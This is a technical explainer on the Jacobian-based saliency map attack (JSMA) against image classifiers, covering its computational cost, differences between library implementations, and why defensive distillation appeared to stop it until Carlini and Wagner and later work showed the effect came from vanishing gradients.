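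Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether people notice changes to photographs at all in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Participants strengthened an alteration step by step until they could just tell the picture from the original. In a photograph of a cat, one alteration changed 288 red values at scattered points, about 0.1% of all the features. The median participant noticed it when each value had moved by 62 on a scale from 0 to 255. When the 288 values were around the cat's eyes, a shift of 37 was enough. Whether people notice changes thus depends on their size and position as well as their number, and JSMA makes each change as large as it can.

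### The first retraining test

Papernot and colleagues also tried a simple defence. They trained a new network on the MNIST training set plus 18,000 adversarial images, then made 9,000 adversarial images against it. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. Applied to the results of the main experiment, these changes imply that the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time but had to change about 43 pixels on average instead of 32. They called the analysis preliminary and concluded only that such training can make networks more robust.

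The gain is modest, perhaps partly because the added images were made against the old network, while the attacker could compute a fresh Jacobian for the new one. Later work makes new adversarial examples throughout training, and the choice of attack matters a great deal. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) trains networks with its own few-pixel attack and leaves other white-box sparse attacks out of the comparison because training with them gave trivial results. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), one network correctly classified 63.8% of ordinary images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 55.3% when a combination of attacks could change ten pixels in each.

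A network can resist sparse changes so strongly that it fails to recognise when an edit has turned one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues tested several networks on edited images that people read as a different digit from the original. An ordinary network gave the same label as people 80% of the time, but one with a defence designed for sparse changes did so only 38% of the time. When they trained networks to withstand progressively larger changes, agreement with people fell further.

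## What the attack costs to run

JSMA takes less than a second on a handwritten digit, but Carlini and Wagner reported that it could not run on ImageNet photographs. The main computations in each round are the Jacobian, which usually takes one backward pass through the network per class, and the search for the best pair of features, whose running time grows with the square of the number of features.

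### The Jacobian

Each round of the attack takes one backward pass per classifier output. A digit classifier has ten outputs, so an attack of 16 rounds, the average reported in 2015, takes about 160 passes. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes requires 1,000 passes per round. The fast gradient sign method takes one pass in total.

Most of these passes are unnecessary. The saliency score uses only alpha and beta, and beta is a sum of derivatives, which equals the derivative of the sum. An attacker can therefore get beta exactly in one pass by differentiating the sum of the non-target logits. A second pass gives alpha, so two passes per round are enough for any number of classes. Only an attack that compares several possible targets needs a separate pass for each class. However, CleverHans, a software library of attacks, computes the derivatives class by class and then adds them up.

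### The search over pairs

An input with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The last column of the table shows the memory needed to store one number for every pair at once.

| Input | Features | Pairs | Memory for one table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 38 MB |
| 224-by-224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 91 GB |
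| 299-by-299 colour photograph | 268,203 | 36.0 billion | 288 GB |

The memory figures are for a square table with a row and a column for each feature, which holds every pair twice, at four bytes per entry. CleverHans needs several such tables at once, with one for the summed target derivatives, one for the summed derivatives of the other classes, and more for the sign conditions and the scores. The 2015 pseudocode needs almost no memory for this step, because it goes through the pairs one by one and keeps only the best so far. A program can also save memory by working through the table in blocks. Neither method reduces the number of pairs to score.

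*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the running time of JSMA as O(M² × N), where M is the number of pixels and N the number of classes. This fits a literal reading of the 2015 pseudocode, which sums the class derivatives again for every pair of pixels. CleverHans sums them once per pixel beforehand, so scoring a pair takes two additions, two sign checks and a multiplication, however many classes there are.

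### The ImageNet limit

Carlini and Wagner tried to compare JSMA with their own attacks on Inception v3, which takes 299-by-299 colour images, or 268,203 input values. They wrote that searching all pairs would require 2³⁶ work on each step, and that this much computation was inherent to JSMA. That figure, about 69 billion, is close to the square of 268,203, so it counts each pair twice. The number of distinct pairs is closer to 2³⁵.

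They also tried JSMA without the pair search and found that success "falls off dramatically", but they give no rate. They therefore recorded JSMA as always failing on ImageNet, entering 0% for both the logit and the probability versions without measuring the full attack's success rate. The 0% for the probability version is also hard to justify by the computation a pair search requires, because that version does not need one.

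The search is slow but possible for the logit version. At a billion pairs a second, one round would take 36 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack changed 410 pixels on average to reach a random ImageNet class. JSMA would need 205 rounds, or about two hours at that speed, to change 410 features, and it might well have to change more than their attack did.

Memory is the tighter limit for programs that hold all pairs at once. Gao and colleagues could not run JSMA on 224-by-224 ImageNet photographs with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, which has 24 GB of memory. A single table of pairs for one such photograph would need nearly four times that much.

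### Ways to avoid the pair search

The simplest remedy is to choose one feature at a time. To change 32 pixels of a digit, the attack then scores 24,592 candidates instead of about 4.7 million pairs. But it takes 32 rounds instead of 16, and so twice as many passes through the network. With logits, it also misses every feature that qualifies only as part of a pair. Combey and colleagues tried both forms in their weighted version of JSMA and found that pairs gave better results despite the extra computation in each round.

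An attacker who computes the score from probabilities can find the best pair by sorting the target derivatives instead of searching. But ranking by logits needed fewer changes in Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 test.

An attacker can keep the logit score but search only a shortlist of features. With 1,000 candidates, a 299-by-299 photograph has 499,500 pairs to score instead of 36 billion. However, a shortlist based on single scores can miss pairs that score well together. The two pixels in the 2015 example score 26.55 together but zero individually, so such a shortlist would drop both.

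A safer rule is to drop a feature only if at least two others have both a higher alpha and a lower beta. This never lowers the best score, because in any pair containing the dropped feature, at least one of those two is not already its partner and can replace it, and the new pair scores at least as well. The rule does not guarantee a short list, because if the features with the highest alphas also have the highest betas, none of them can be dropped.

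FastJSMA reduces computation by computing two gradients instead of the full Jacobian, picking single pixels, dropping those below a threshold, and trying only a shortlist of likely classes. Gao and colleagues compared it with a non-targeted version of JSMA on ResNet18, a common image classifier, allowing eight changed pixels on the CIFAR datasets. FastJSMA succeeded on 43.98% of CIFAR-10 images, against 43.79% for JSMA, and on 45.30% of CIFAR-100 images, against 43.87%. It also ran on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 54.89% of photographs with up to 196 changed pixels.

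FastJSMA's formulation is not mathematically equivalent to JSMA's, although Gao and colleagues describe it that way. JSMA multiplies alpha by beta and requires each to have the right sign, whereas FastJSMA rescales its two gradients and adds them, so the sum can be large when only one of them is. The similar success rates are therefore an experimental result for these networks and may not carry over to targeted attacks. Two exact backward passes would have avoided computing the full Jacobian without changing JSMA's score.

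Processing images in batches makes better use of a graphics processor without changing the algorithm, but memory use grows with the batch size. One table of pairs takes about 2.5 GB for 1,000 digits and 38 GB for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A batch also runs until its slowest image has finished, so one failed attempt keeps the whole batch running to the limit on rounds.

### Measured times

Papernot and colleagues reported that generating each adversarial digit took less than a second on a machine with an Intel Xeon E5-2680 v3 processor and an Nvidia K5200 graphics processor. The slowest part was building the saliency map from the Jacobian, which they expected better use of the graphics processor to speed up.

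Combey and colleagues later timed the CleverHans version. It made nine adversarial digits in 2 seconds on a laptop with two processor cores. They then used a machine with an Intel Xeon 6126 and an Nvidia Tesla P100 to attack the first 1,000 MNIST test images, targeting every other class for each image.

| Task | Hardware | Total time | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 attempts | Two-core laptop | 2 s | 0.22 s |
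| 9,000 attempts, one by one | Xeon 6126 and Tesla P100 | 3,964 s | 0.44 s |
| 9,000 attempts, in batches of 1,000 | Xeon 6126 and Tesla P100 | About 250 s | 0.03 s |

Batching made the attack about 16 times faster. When the server ran attempts one at a time, it took twice as long per attempt as the laptop, perhaps because the laptop ran its nine attempts together, or because a small network uses only a fraction of a large graphics processor's capacity. The two weighted versions, which need fewer rounds, were up to 1.4 times as fast as JSMA when attempts ran one at a time, but all three took about the same time in large batches.

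Running time depends on the code as much as on the hardware. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans implementation of JSMA 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy, and their own L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than this optimized version. They did not publish exact times because they had parallelized only some of the attacks and thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none.

Gao and colleagues report that JSMA took 11.8 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 61.2 on CIFAR-100. Images in both datasets have 3,072 features, so the number of feature pairs is the same, but the number of classes rises from 10 to 100. If every class adds the same amount of time, each adds roughly 0.55 milliseconds, and roughly 6.3 milliseconds do not depend on the number of classes. The class-dependent work would then take nearly half the time with 10 classes and about 90% with 100. Summing the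 non-target logits before differentiating would remove most of that work. FastJSMA took 0.34 and 0.75 milliseconds on the same two datasets.

### One name, several algorithms

Implementations of JSMA can give quite different results. On one MNIST network, with changes limited to 10% of the pixels, the CleverHans version succeeded about 95% of the time, while another implementation based on its code succeeded about 72%.

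CleverHans, a commonly used library, has an implementation close to the 2015 attack. Its TensorFlow 1 code uses logits, scores all pairs, and saturates each chosen feature by default (θ = 1). The default distortion limit is 100%, so the attack may change every feature. Unlike the 2015 loop, it removes a feature from the search set after one change, even if the feature hasn't reached the end of its range. This makes no difference when θ = 1, but when θ = 0.1 it prevents any feature from moving by more than 0.1.

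The same code implements the decreasing attack incorrectly, so tests that used it did not measure that attack. When θ is negative, the code selects features that the attack should lower, but then subtracts θ, which raises them. With θ = −1, a pixel at 0.3 goes to 1.3, outside the permitted range.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox avoids the pair search by taking the two features with the largest target derivatives. This shortcut relies on the derivatives coming from probabilities. The defaults are currently θ = 0.1, one image per batch, and no effective limit on the number of features. With this θ, a blank pixel takes ten steps to saturate instead of one, so the default attack differs greatly from the main 2015 experiment.

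In a query on the toolbox's GitHub page, *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, HIT1180300227 pointed out that the toolbox's code does not follow the 2015 formula. The attack still worked, cutting an intrusion detector's accuracy from 90% to 20%. The reply was that the toolbox neglects the terms for the other classes, which may often be small. If the network returns probabilities, those terms are redundant rather than small. If it returns logits, leaving them out loses information, and the attack ranks features by alpha alone, which matches neither the -F nor the -Z version.

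adversarial-attacks-pytorch searches a full table of pairs, as CleverHans does, but rounds the number of iterations up instead of down. At a limit of 14.5% on MNIST, it therefore allows 114 pixels instead of 112, slightly over the limit. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma* describes selecting "the dimension which produces the maximum error", which suggests one feature at a time.

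## Why defensive distillation stopped the attack

Defensive distillation is a training method for making neural networks resist adversarial examples. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) reported that it reduced JSMA's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. The method makes a network's probabilities so extreme that the derivatives ranked by JSMA can round to zero.

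### Training on another network's probabilities

The method adds a temperature T to the softmax function, which divides every logit before exponentiating it:

Fⱼ = exp(Zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ / T)

An ordinary softmax has T = 1. For the same logits, raising T makes the probabilities more even. In the earlier example, "3" had a probability of 0.84 and "8" had 0.11. Raising T to 10 changes these to 0.15 and 0.12, and gives each other digit 0.09.

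Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images at T, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

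Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced distillation as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size. Its labels carry more information than ordinary ones. For example, a badly written 7 might be labeled 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" instead of just "7".

Resetting the temperature in the last step changes only the probabilities and their derivatives. It never changes a classification, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which one is largest.

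### The argument for lower sensitivity

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that large derivatives make adversarial examples easy to find, because small changes to the input then change the output a lot, and that a defence should therefore reduce them. Dividing the logits by a temperature T adds a factor of 1/T to the softmax derivative, which also depends on the probabilities at that temperature. They conclude that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces every derivative, but this is not true in general. Suppose there are two classes, their logits differ by 10, and brightening a pixel closes the gap at rate 1. At T = 1, the less likely class has a derivative of about 0.000045. At T = 10, its probability is 0.27, so its derivative is 0.27 × 0.73 / 10, or about 0.02, more than 400 times larger. A higher temperature reduces the derivative only once the probabilities are fairly even.

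Setting T back to 1 in the last step is a bigger problem for the argument. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the weights retain the low sensitivity learned at high temperature, though they say this needs further formal analysis. But the factor of 1/T implies that sensitivity increases at the boundary between two classes. Both probabilities are 0.5 there at any temperature, so resetting T from 100 to 1 makes the derivative 100 times larger. The finished network's probabilities change very steeply at the boundary and hardly at all away from it.

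They also argue that the teacher's probabilities keep the second network from overfitting the training images. They support this with results from learning theory but do not claim to have proved it. As they point out, ideal training would make the second network reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly, so any advantage over the teacher must come from imperfect training.

### The 2016 evaluation

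The tests used two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. For each network, Papernot and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and targeted each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts. The attack used softmax probabilities and could change at most 112 features, the same limit as in 2015, which is only 3.6% of the features in a CIFAR-10 image.

They repeated the attack on networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100.

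| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA success, no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| JSMA success, T = 20 | 1.34% | 16.76% |
| JSMA success, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |
| Accuracy, no distillation | 99.51% | 80.95% |
| Accuracy, T = 20 | 99.05% | 81.39% |

At T = 100, the attack succeeded in about 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. Distillation without a raised temperature did little. Carlini and Wagner give the original MNIST success rates as 91% at T = 1 and 24% at T = 5. The 2016 paper also gives a success rate of 89.9% for the undistilled CIFAR-10 network, but the difference is only 18 attempts and does not affect the result.

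The defence reduced accuracy only slightly. The MNIST network lost less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature, and the CIFAR-10 network lost at most 1.37 points and sometimes became more accurate.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the average size of the derivatives for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They describe this as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and take it as evidence of a smoother network.

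Defensive distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) ran this attack on all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3. It succeeded on 88.03% of them without distillation and on less than 1.5% at T = 100. This result supports the defense less than it seems to, because the attack also uses derivatives that pass through the softmax. But vanishing derivatives may not be the whole explanation, since Carlini and Wagner note that dividing the logits by T does not make this attack succeed, and they could not explain why.

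### How the derivatives become zero

Training at a high temperature produces large logits. The training loss depends on the logits only after division by T, so the logits must be 100 times as large at T = 100 to give the same probabilities as at T = 1. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 requires a logit gap of 4.6 at T = 1 and 460 at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values). The mean was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457, so the norm varied greatly from image to image.

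When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax exponentiates these large logits without dividing them first, so it saturates and one class gets almost all the probability. For the ambiguous 7, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 100 correspond to a logit gap of 40.5, which at T = 1 gives "1" a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The finished network's probabilities no longer reflect the resemblance between digits that the teacher's labels were meant to convey.

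With two classes, the derivative of the target's probability is

α = Fₜ × F𝒸 × r

where c is the current class and r is the rate at which the target's logit gains on the current one. Suppose r is 2 for pixel A and 1 for pixel B when the logit gap is 10. Making all the logits 100 times as large increases the gap to 1,000 and the two rates to 200 and 100.

| | Logit gap of 10 | Logit gap of 1,000 |
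|---|---|---|
| Target's probability | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| Exact α for pixel A | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴³² |
| Exact α for pixel B | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴³³ |
| 32-bit α for pixel A | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 32-bit α for pixel B | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and numbers lose precision below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Pixel A would still be twice as good as pixel B in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic both have α = 0 and β = 0, so both score zero and JSMA-F cannot rank one above the other.

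A gap of 1,000 is extreme, since two logits cannot differ by more than the L1 norm of the logits, which averaged 482. But much smaller gaps have the same effect. With r = 100, α rounds to zero at a gap of about 108. The saliency score reaches zero at a gap of only about 56, because in the -F version it equals α².

The 2016 experiments used 32-bit arithmetic. An average derivative below 10⁻⁴⁰ is in the range where precision is lost, so many of the 7,908 images probably had derivatives of exactly zero. The reported reduction by a factor of 10³⁰ is therefore weak evidence of smoothness.

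Other results in the 2016 paper also suggest saturation. At T = 20, the CIFAR-10 network classified 81.39% of images correctly, and its confidence averaged 81.06% when misclassified images counted as zero, so its average confidence on the images it got right was 99.6%. Papernot and colleagues also trained an MNIST network without distillation, using fixed labels of 0.9 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They attribute the difference between this network and the distilled one to the information in the teacher's probabilities, but logit size explains it at least as well, because a network can match the fixed labels with a gap of only about 4.5 between the correct digit's logit and the others.

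The CIFAR-10 figures that Papernot and colleagues report don't fit the explanation that distillation enlarges the logits until the derivatives vanish at T = 1. The network's highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. An average of 0.11 at T = 40 implies a typical logit gap of about 4, which is far too small for the derivatives to vanish at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues may have raised the temperature of a network trained at T = 1, in which case the logits would not have grown.

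Later work shows that the effect requires neither a second network nor a defence. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained single networks at various temperatures on ordinary labels and attacked them at T = 1. Under projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 0% when trained at T = 1, 0.56% at T = 10, 91.09% at T = 30 and 94.29% at T = 100. But under an attack from Carlini and Wagner, the T = 100 network's accuracy was only 37.32%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the resistance to the way the network arranges its classes, and they acknowledge that it does not extend to targeted attacks. They also say that attacking at T = 1 avoids weakening the gradients, but it weakens them when the logits are enlarged.

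Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found vanishing gradients in ordinary networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The gradient was exactly zero for a mark with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, but nonzero for a similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify the gap between the two largest logits as a main influence on errors in computed gradients, and they divide the logits by this gap before computing the gradient.

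### What the failed attempts could show

Multiplying the weights and biases of an undistilled network's last layer by 100 would produce much the same results in this evaluation. Every logit would become 100 times as large, which would saturate the softmax. JSMA-F would then fail on many images and the measured derivatives would shrink enormously, even though every image would keep its label and every adversarial example would still work. The evaluation therefore could not distinguish this change from a real improvement in robustness.

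Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did the reverse by dividing the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant. Almost all of the defence's gradients had been zero, and projected gradient descent had been ineffective. The division made the attack much more effective without changing any of the network's decisions. An attack can also avoid the problem by using differences between logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its attack of this type gives the same result however much the logits are scaled.

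In an extreme case, Mahmood and colleagues let an attack on ballot classifiers change every pixel by any amount, enough to turn an empty bubble into a filled one. One network still classified every image correctly when the attack used the usual training loss, but its accuracy fell to zero when the attack used the difference between logits.

Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to estimate how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at T = 20, just under the attack's limit of 14.29%, or 112 pixels. If failed attempts were counted as 112 changed pixels, the estimate mainly reflects how often the attack failed. Even a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance.

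They also argued that knowing about the defence would not clearly help an attacker, because existing attacks were "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". But JSMA is a greedy search and is not guaranteed to be even approximately optimal, so adversarial examples that change at most 112 pixels may exist even when it fails to find them.

One easy way to check the defence was to make adversarial images against the undistilled network and try them on the distilled one. Papernot and colleagues knew that other networks often misclassify such images too, and they cited this to justify assuming a powerful attacker, but they did not report that test. Carlini and Wagner later broke the defence with a modified version of JSMA, and then broke it again with images made against an undistilled network.

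## How small changes to the attack defeated distillation

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with three small changes to JSMA. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, where the original had succeeded only 0.45% of the time. Later results suggest that these changes were unnecessary, because the logit version from 2015 also works on distilled networks.

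### The modified attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the nine-layer MNIST network from the 2016 evaluation. It reached 99.4% accuracy without distillation and 99.1% with it. Starting from the logit version of JSMA, they made three changes:

1. Differentiate the softmax probabilities instead of the logits.
2. Divide the logits by T before applying the softmax.
3. Rank by the difference α − β instead of the product −αβ.

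With these changes, searching over pairs no longer helped, so the attack chooses one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel with the largest value of

2 ∂F̂ₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xᵢ

where F̂ is the probability computed from the divided logits and the sum runs over all ten classes. Since that sum is zero for probabilities, the rule picks the pixel with the largest target derivative.

Carlini and Wagner found the difference slightly more effective than the product. When computed from probabilities, both rank pixels identically as long as some pixel has a positive α, so the gain must come from other cases. The product is α², which rounds to zero sooner than α does. The product is also zero for every pixel when no α is positive, whereas the difference still selects one.

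Most of the improvement comes from dividing the logits by T. In the earlier example of two pixels, a logit gap of 1,000 made both derivatives round to zero. Dividing by 100 reduces the gap to 10, and pixel A again scores twice as high as pixel B. The attacker uses the division only to rank pixels, and the network still classifies each altered image at T = 1.

Successful attacks changed 36.4 pixels on average. The attack also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, which would make the distilled network the easier target. Carlini and Wagner warn that this is "not an entirely fair comparison", because they designed their changes to the attack for distilled networks.

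The paper also does not specify what the undistilled network's logits were divided by. If the divisor was still 100, every digit would have had a probability of about 0.1, because those logits were already small. The attack would then have weighted all the classes equally, much as the logit version does. It is fairer to compare each network under an attack that suits it. The original JSMA had reached 95.89% on an undistilled network, almost the same as the modified attack's 96.4% on the distilled one.

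### Why larger logits do not explain the original failure

Carlini and Wagner attribute the original attack's failure to a flaw in its logit version, JSMA-Z, which treats all classes equally. They argue that distillation makes the logits about T times as large, which magnifies this flaw until the attack fails.

Larger logits alone cannot have this effect. Multiplying every logit by T multiplies both alpha and beta by T, so the score becomes

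−(Tα)(Tβ) = T² × (−αβ)

All the scores grow by the same factor and no sign changes, so the attack picks the same pixels in the same order and succeeds after the same number of rounds. In a network with logits a hundredth of the size, the pixel in Carlini and Wagner's example would raise the two logits by 0.1 and 0.15 instead of 10 and 15, and JSMA-Z would still reject it.

Distillation does not simply multiply every logit by the same constant, so it could still weaken JSMA-Z by changing the logits relative to one another. But Carlini and Wagner measured only the logits' overall size. The mean L1 norm grew 83-fold and its standard deviation 71-fold, which is roughly what multiplying by a constant would produce.

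The explanation also concerns the wrong version of the attack, since the 2016 evaluation used probabilities. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this in a footnote and say that it does not change their results. The modified attack does still succeed, but the original one failed because the derivatives of the probabilities rounded to zero, not for the reason they give.

Carlini and Wagner give this reason for JSMA-F's failure in the final version of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). They keep the argument about larger logits for JSMA-Z, which they say "fails for a completely different reason".

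### The logit version succeeds on distilled networks

Wiyatno and Xu tested both versions in 2018 on networks distilled at T = 100. The -F attacks almost always failed, while the -Z attacks almost always succeeded.

| Success rate at T = 100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing, -F | 0.1% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Decreasing, -F | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Increasing, -Z | 100% | 100% | 100% |
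| Decreasing, -Z | 98.7% | 95.6% | 100% |

Distillation did not consistently make the -Z attack change more pixels either. On MNIST, the version that increases pixel values changed 37.1 pixels on average at T = 100, compared with 52.0 at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 42.2 to 46.8.

The few -F successes also fit the rounding explanation. On MNIST, the increasing attack changed only 2.6 pixels on average when it succeeded, so those images were probably already close to a class boundary, where the derivatives don't round to zero.

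Wiyatno and Xu point out that their -Z results contradict Carlini and Wagner's 2017 claim that all previous attacks failed at T = 100. The difference in protocol is too small to explain the contradiction. Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target, while Carlini and Wagner also reported a random target and the hardest one. Neither group limited the number of changes, and both used the network design from the 2016 defence.

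Choosing the easiest target raises the attack's success rate, and a limit of 112 pixels would have stopped some attempts at harder targets, but neither could turn a nearly perfect success rate into complete failure. Carlini and Wagner give no separate success rates for JSMA-Z on distilled networks, so their claim about it may rest on the argument about larger logits. The scaling calculation and the 2018 measurements both support Wiyatno and Xu. If they are right, Papernot and colleagues could have broken their own defence with the attack they published in 2015.

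### The "JSMA exception"

Katzir and Elovici (2019) offer another explanation in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*. They argue that defensive distillation stops non-targeted attacks but cannot stop targeted ones. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled it at T = 30. The fast gradient sign method failed against the distilled network, but a targeted version succeeded.

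Their argument uses the derivative of the training loss with respect to each logit:

∂L/∂Zᵢ = Fᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the class the loss treats as correct and 0 for the others. A non-targeted attack uses the true class, whose probability in a distilled network is almost 1, so the derivative for its logit is almost zero. A targeted attack uses the target class, whose probability is almost 0, so the derivative for its logit is about −1.

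JSMA failed against distillation even though it is a targeted attack. Katzir and Elovici explain this exception by describing each pair as one pixel that lowers the true class's score and one that raises the target's. They argue that distillation removes the derivative needed to find the first pixel, so the attack cannot complete a pair.

JSMA instead adds the two pixels' derivatives and tests the sums, and beta covers all the non-target classes. When the attack uses probabilities, the target's derivative vanishes too. Katzir and Elovici's appendix gives the derivative of a class's probability with respect to its logit as Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ), which for the target class approaches zero as its probability does.

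JSMA-F differs from their targeted attack in the logarithm in the training loss, which cancels the tiny factor Fₜ. In exact arithmetic the two rank pixels identically, but a program that computes α first may round it to zero before any division. JSMA-F could therefore work on a distilled network without dividing the logits by T if it differentiated the logarithm directly.

Wiyatno and Xu's results also count against the idea that distillation's effectiveness depends on whether the attack is targeted. At T = 100, their non-targeted variants succeeded on at least 99.9% of MNIST images when they used logits, but on 0.1% when they used probabilities.

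Even in Katzir and Elovici's two-class experiment, the difference between the two versions of the fast gradient sign method must come from rounding. With only two classes, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so in exact arithmetic both versions shift any given pixel in the same direction. They can differ only when one set of derivatives has become too small for the computer to represent.

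Katzir and Elovici also trained a single network at high temperature, without a teacher. They found it as resistant as a network trained with the full distillation procedure, which is further evidence that the resistance did not come from the teacher's probabilities.

### Stronger attacks and transferred images

In their first response, a short report dated 19 July 2016, the defenders Papernot and McDaniel showed that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. They did not test or mention the modified JSMA.

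Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks for all three distance measures. The L2 attack minimises the squared length of the change plus a constant times

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ)

The first term inside the outer brackets is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. At κ = 0, the loss stops decreasing once the target's logit is the highest. With a larger κ, it keeps decreasing until the target leads by κ. Because the formula uses differences between logits, the saturated softmax does not affect it. The 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues fails on distilled networks with its usual loss but works when this formula replaces it.

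For their L0 attack, Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding the pixel that contributes least, until too few pixels remain to change the class.

All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the average distance to a randomly chosen class.

| Average distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, T = 100 | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, T = 100 |
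|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where they also found no relation between temperature and L2 distance (a correlation of −0.05), but it understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled. Even after that increase, the L∞ distance was only 0.023, or about six steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

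They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by making adversarial digits against an ordinary network and giving them to the distilled one. Digits that barely fooled the first network often failed on the second, so they raised κ, which sets how confident the first network must be in its mistake. Nearly all the images transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20, but reaching that rate against the distilled network took κ = 40.

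### Extended distillation

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence by transferring adversarial examples from another model or by optimisation. They attributed the second weakness to gradient masking, in which the defence removes the gradients an attack needs without removing the network's errors. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an outlier class for suspicious inputs.

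The first network processes each training image 20 times with some of its units randomly switched off. The more its logits vary between runs, the less certain it is. If u is an image's uncertainty divided by the highest in the training set, the second network learns from a label that gives 0.9u to the outlier class and 1 − 0.9u to the correct digit. To counter smaller perturbations, Papernot and McDaniel also added a term to the training loss based on the gap between the correct digit's logit and the highest other logit.

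The defended network was 97.28% accurate on MNIST, against 98.41% for an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. Without the defence, JSMA succeeded 92.2% of the time, the fast gradient method 90.8% and an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's 96.0%. The defended network correctly labelled or rejected a large fraction of the images from JSMA and the fast gradient method when the change had a Euclidean length below 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

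JSMA can reach a length of 4 by saturating only 16 blank pixels, whereas the successful attacks of 2015 changed about 32 pixels on average. Papernot and McDaniel observe that perturbations longer than 5 start to alter the digit itself, which leaves only a narrow range where the defence is weak and the original digit is still clear.

The evaluation was better designed than the one in 2016. Papernot and McDaniel transferred images from both defended and undefended networks, and these images did about as well as direct attacks. If the defence had merely hidden its gradients, the transferred images should have done much better. But Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary, and they tested only MNIST, with general-purpose attacks that were not designed around the uncertainty labels.

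### Gradient masking after distillation

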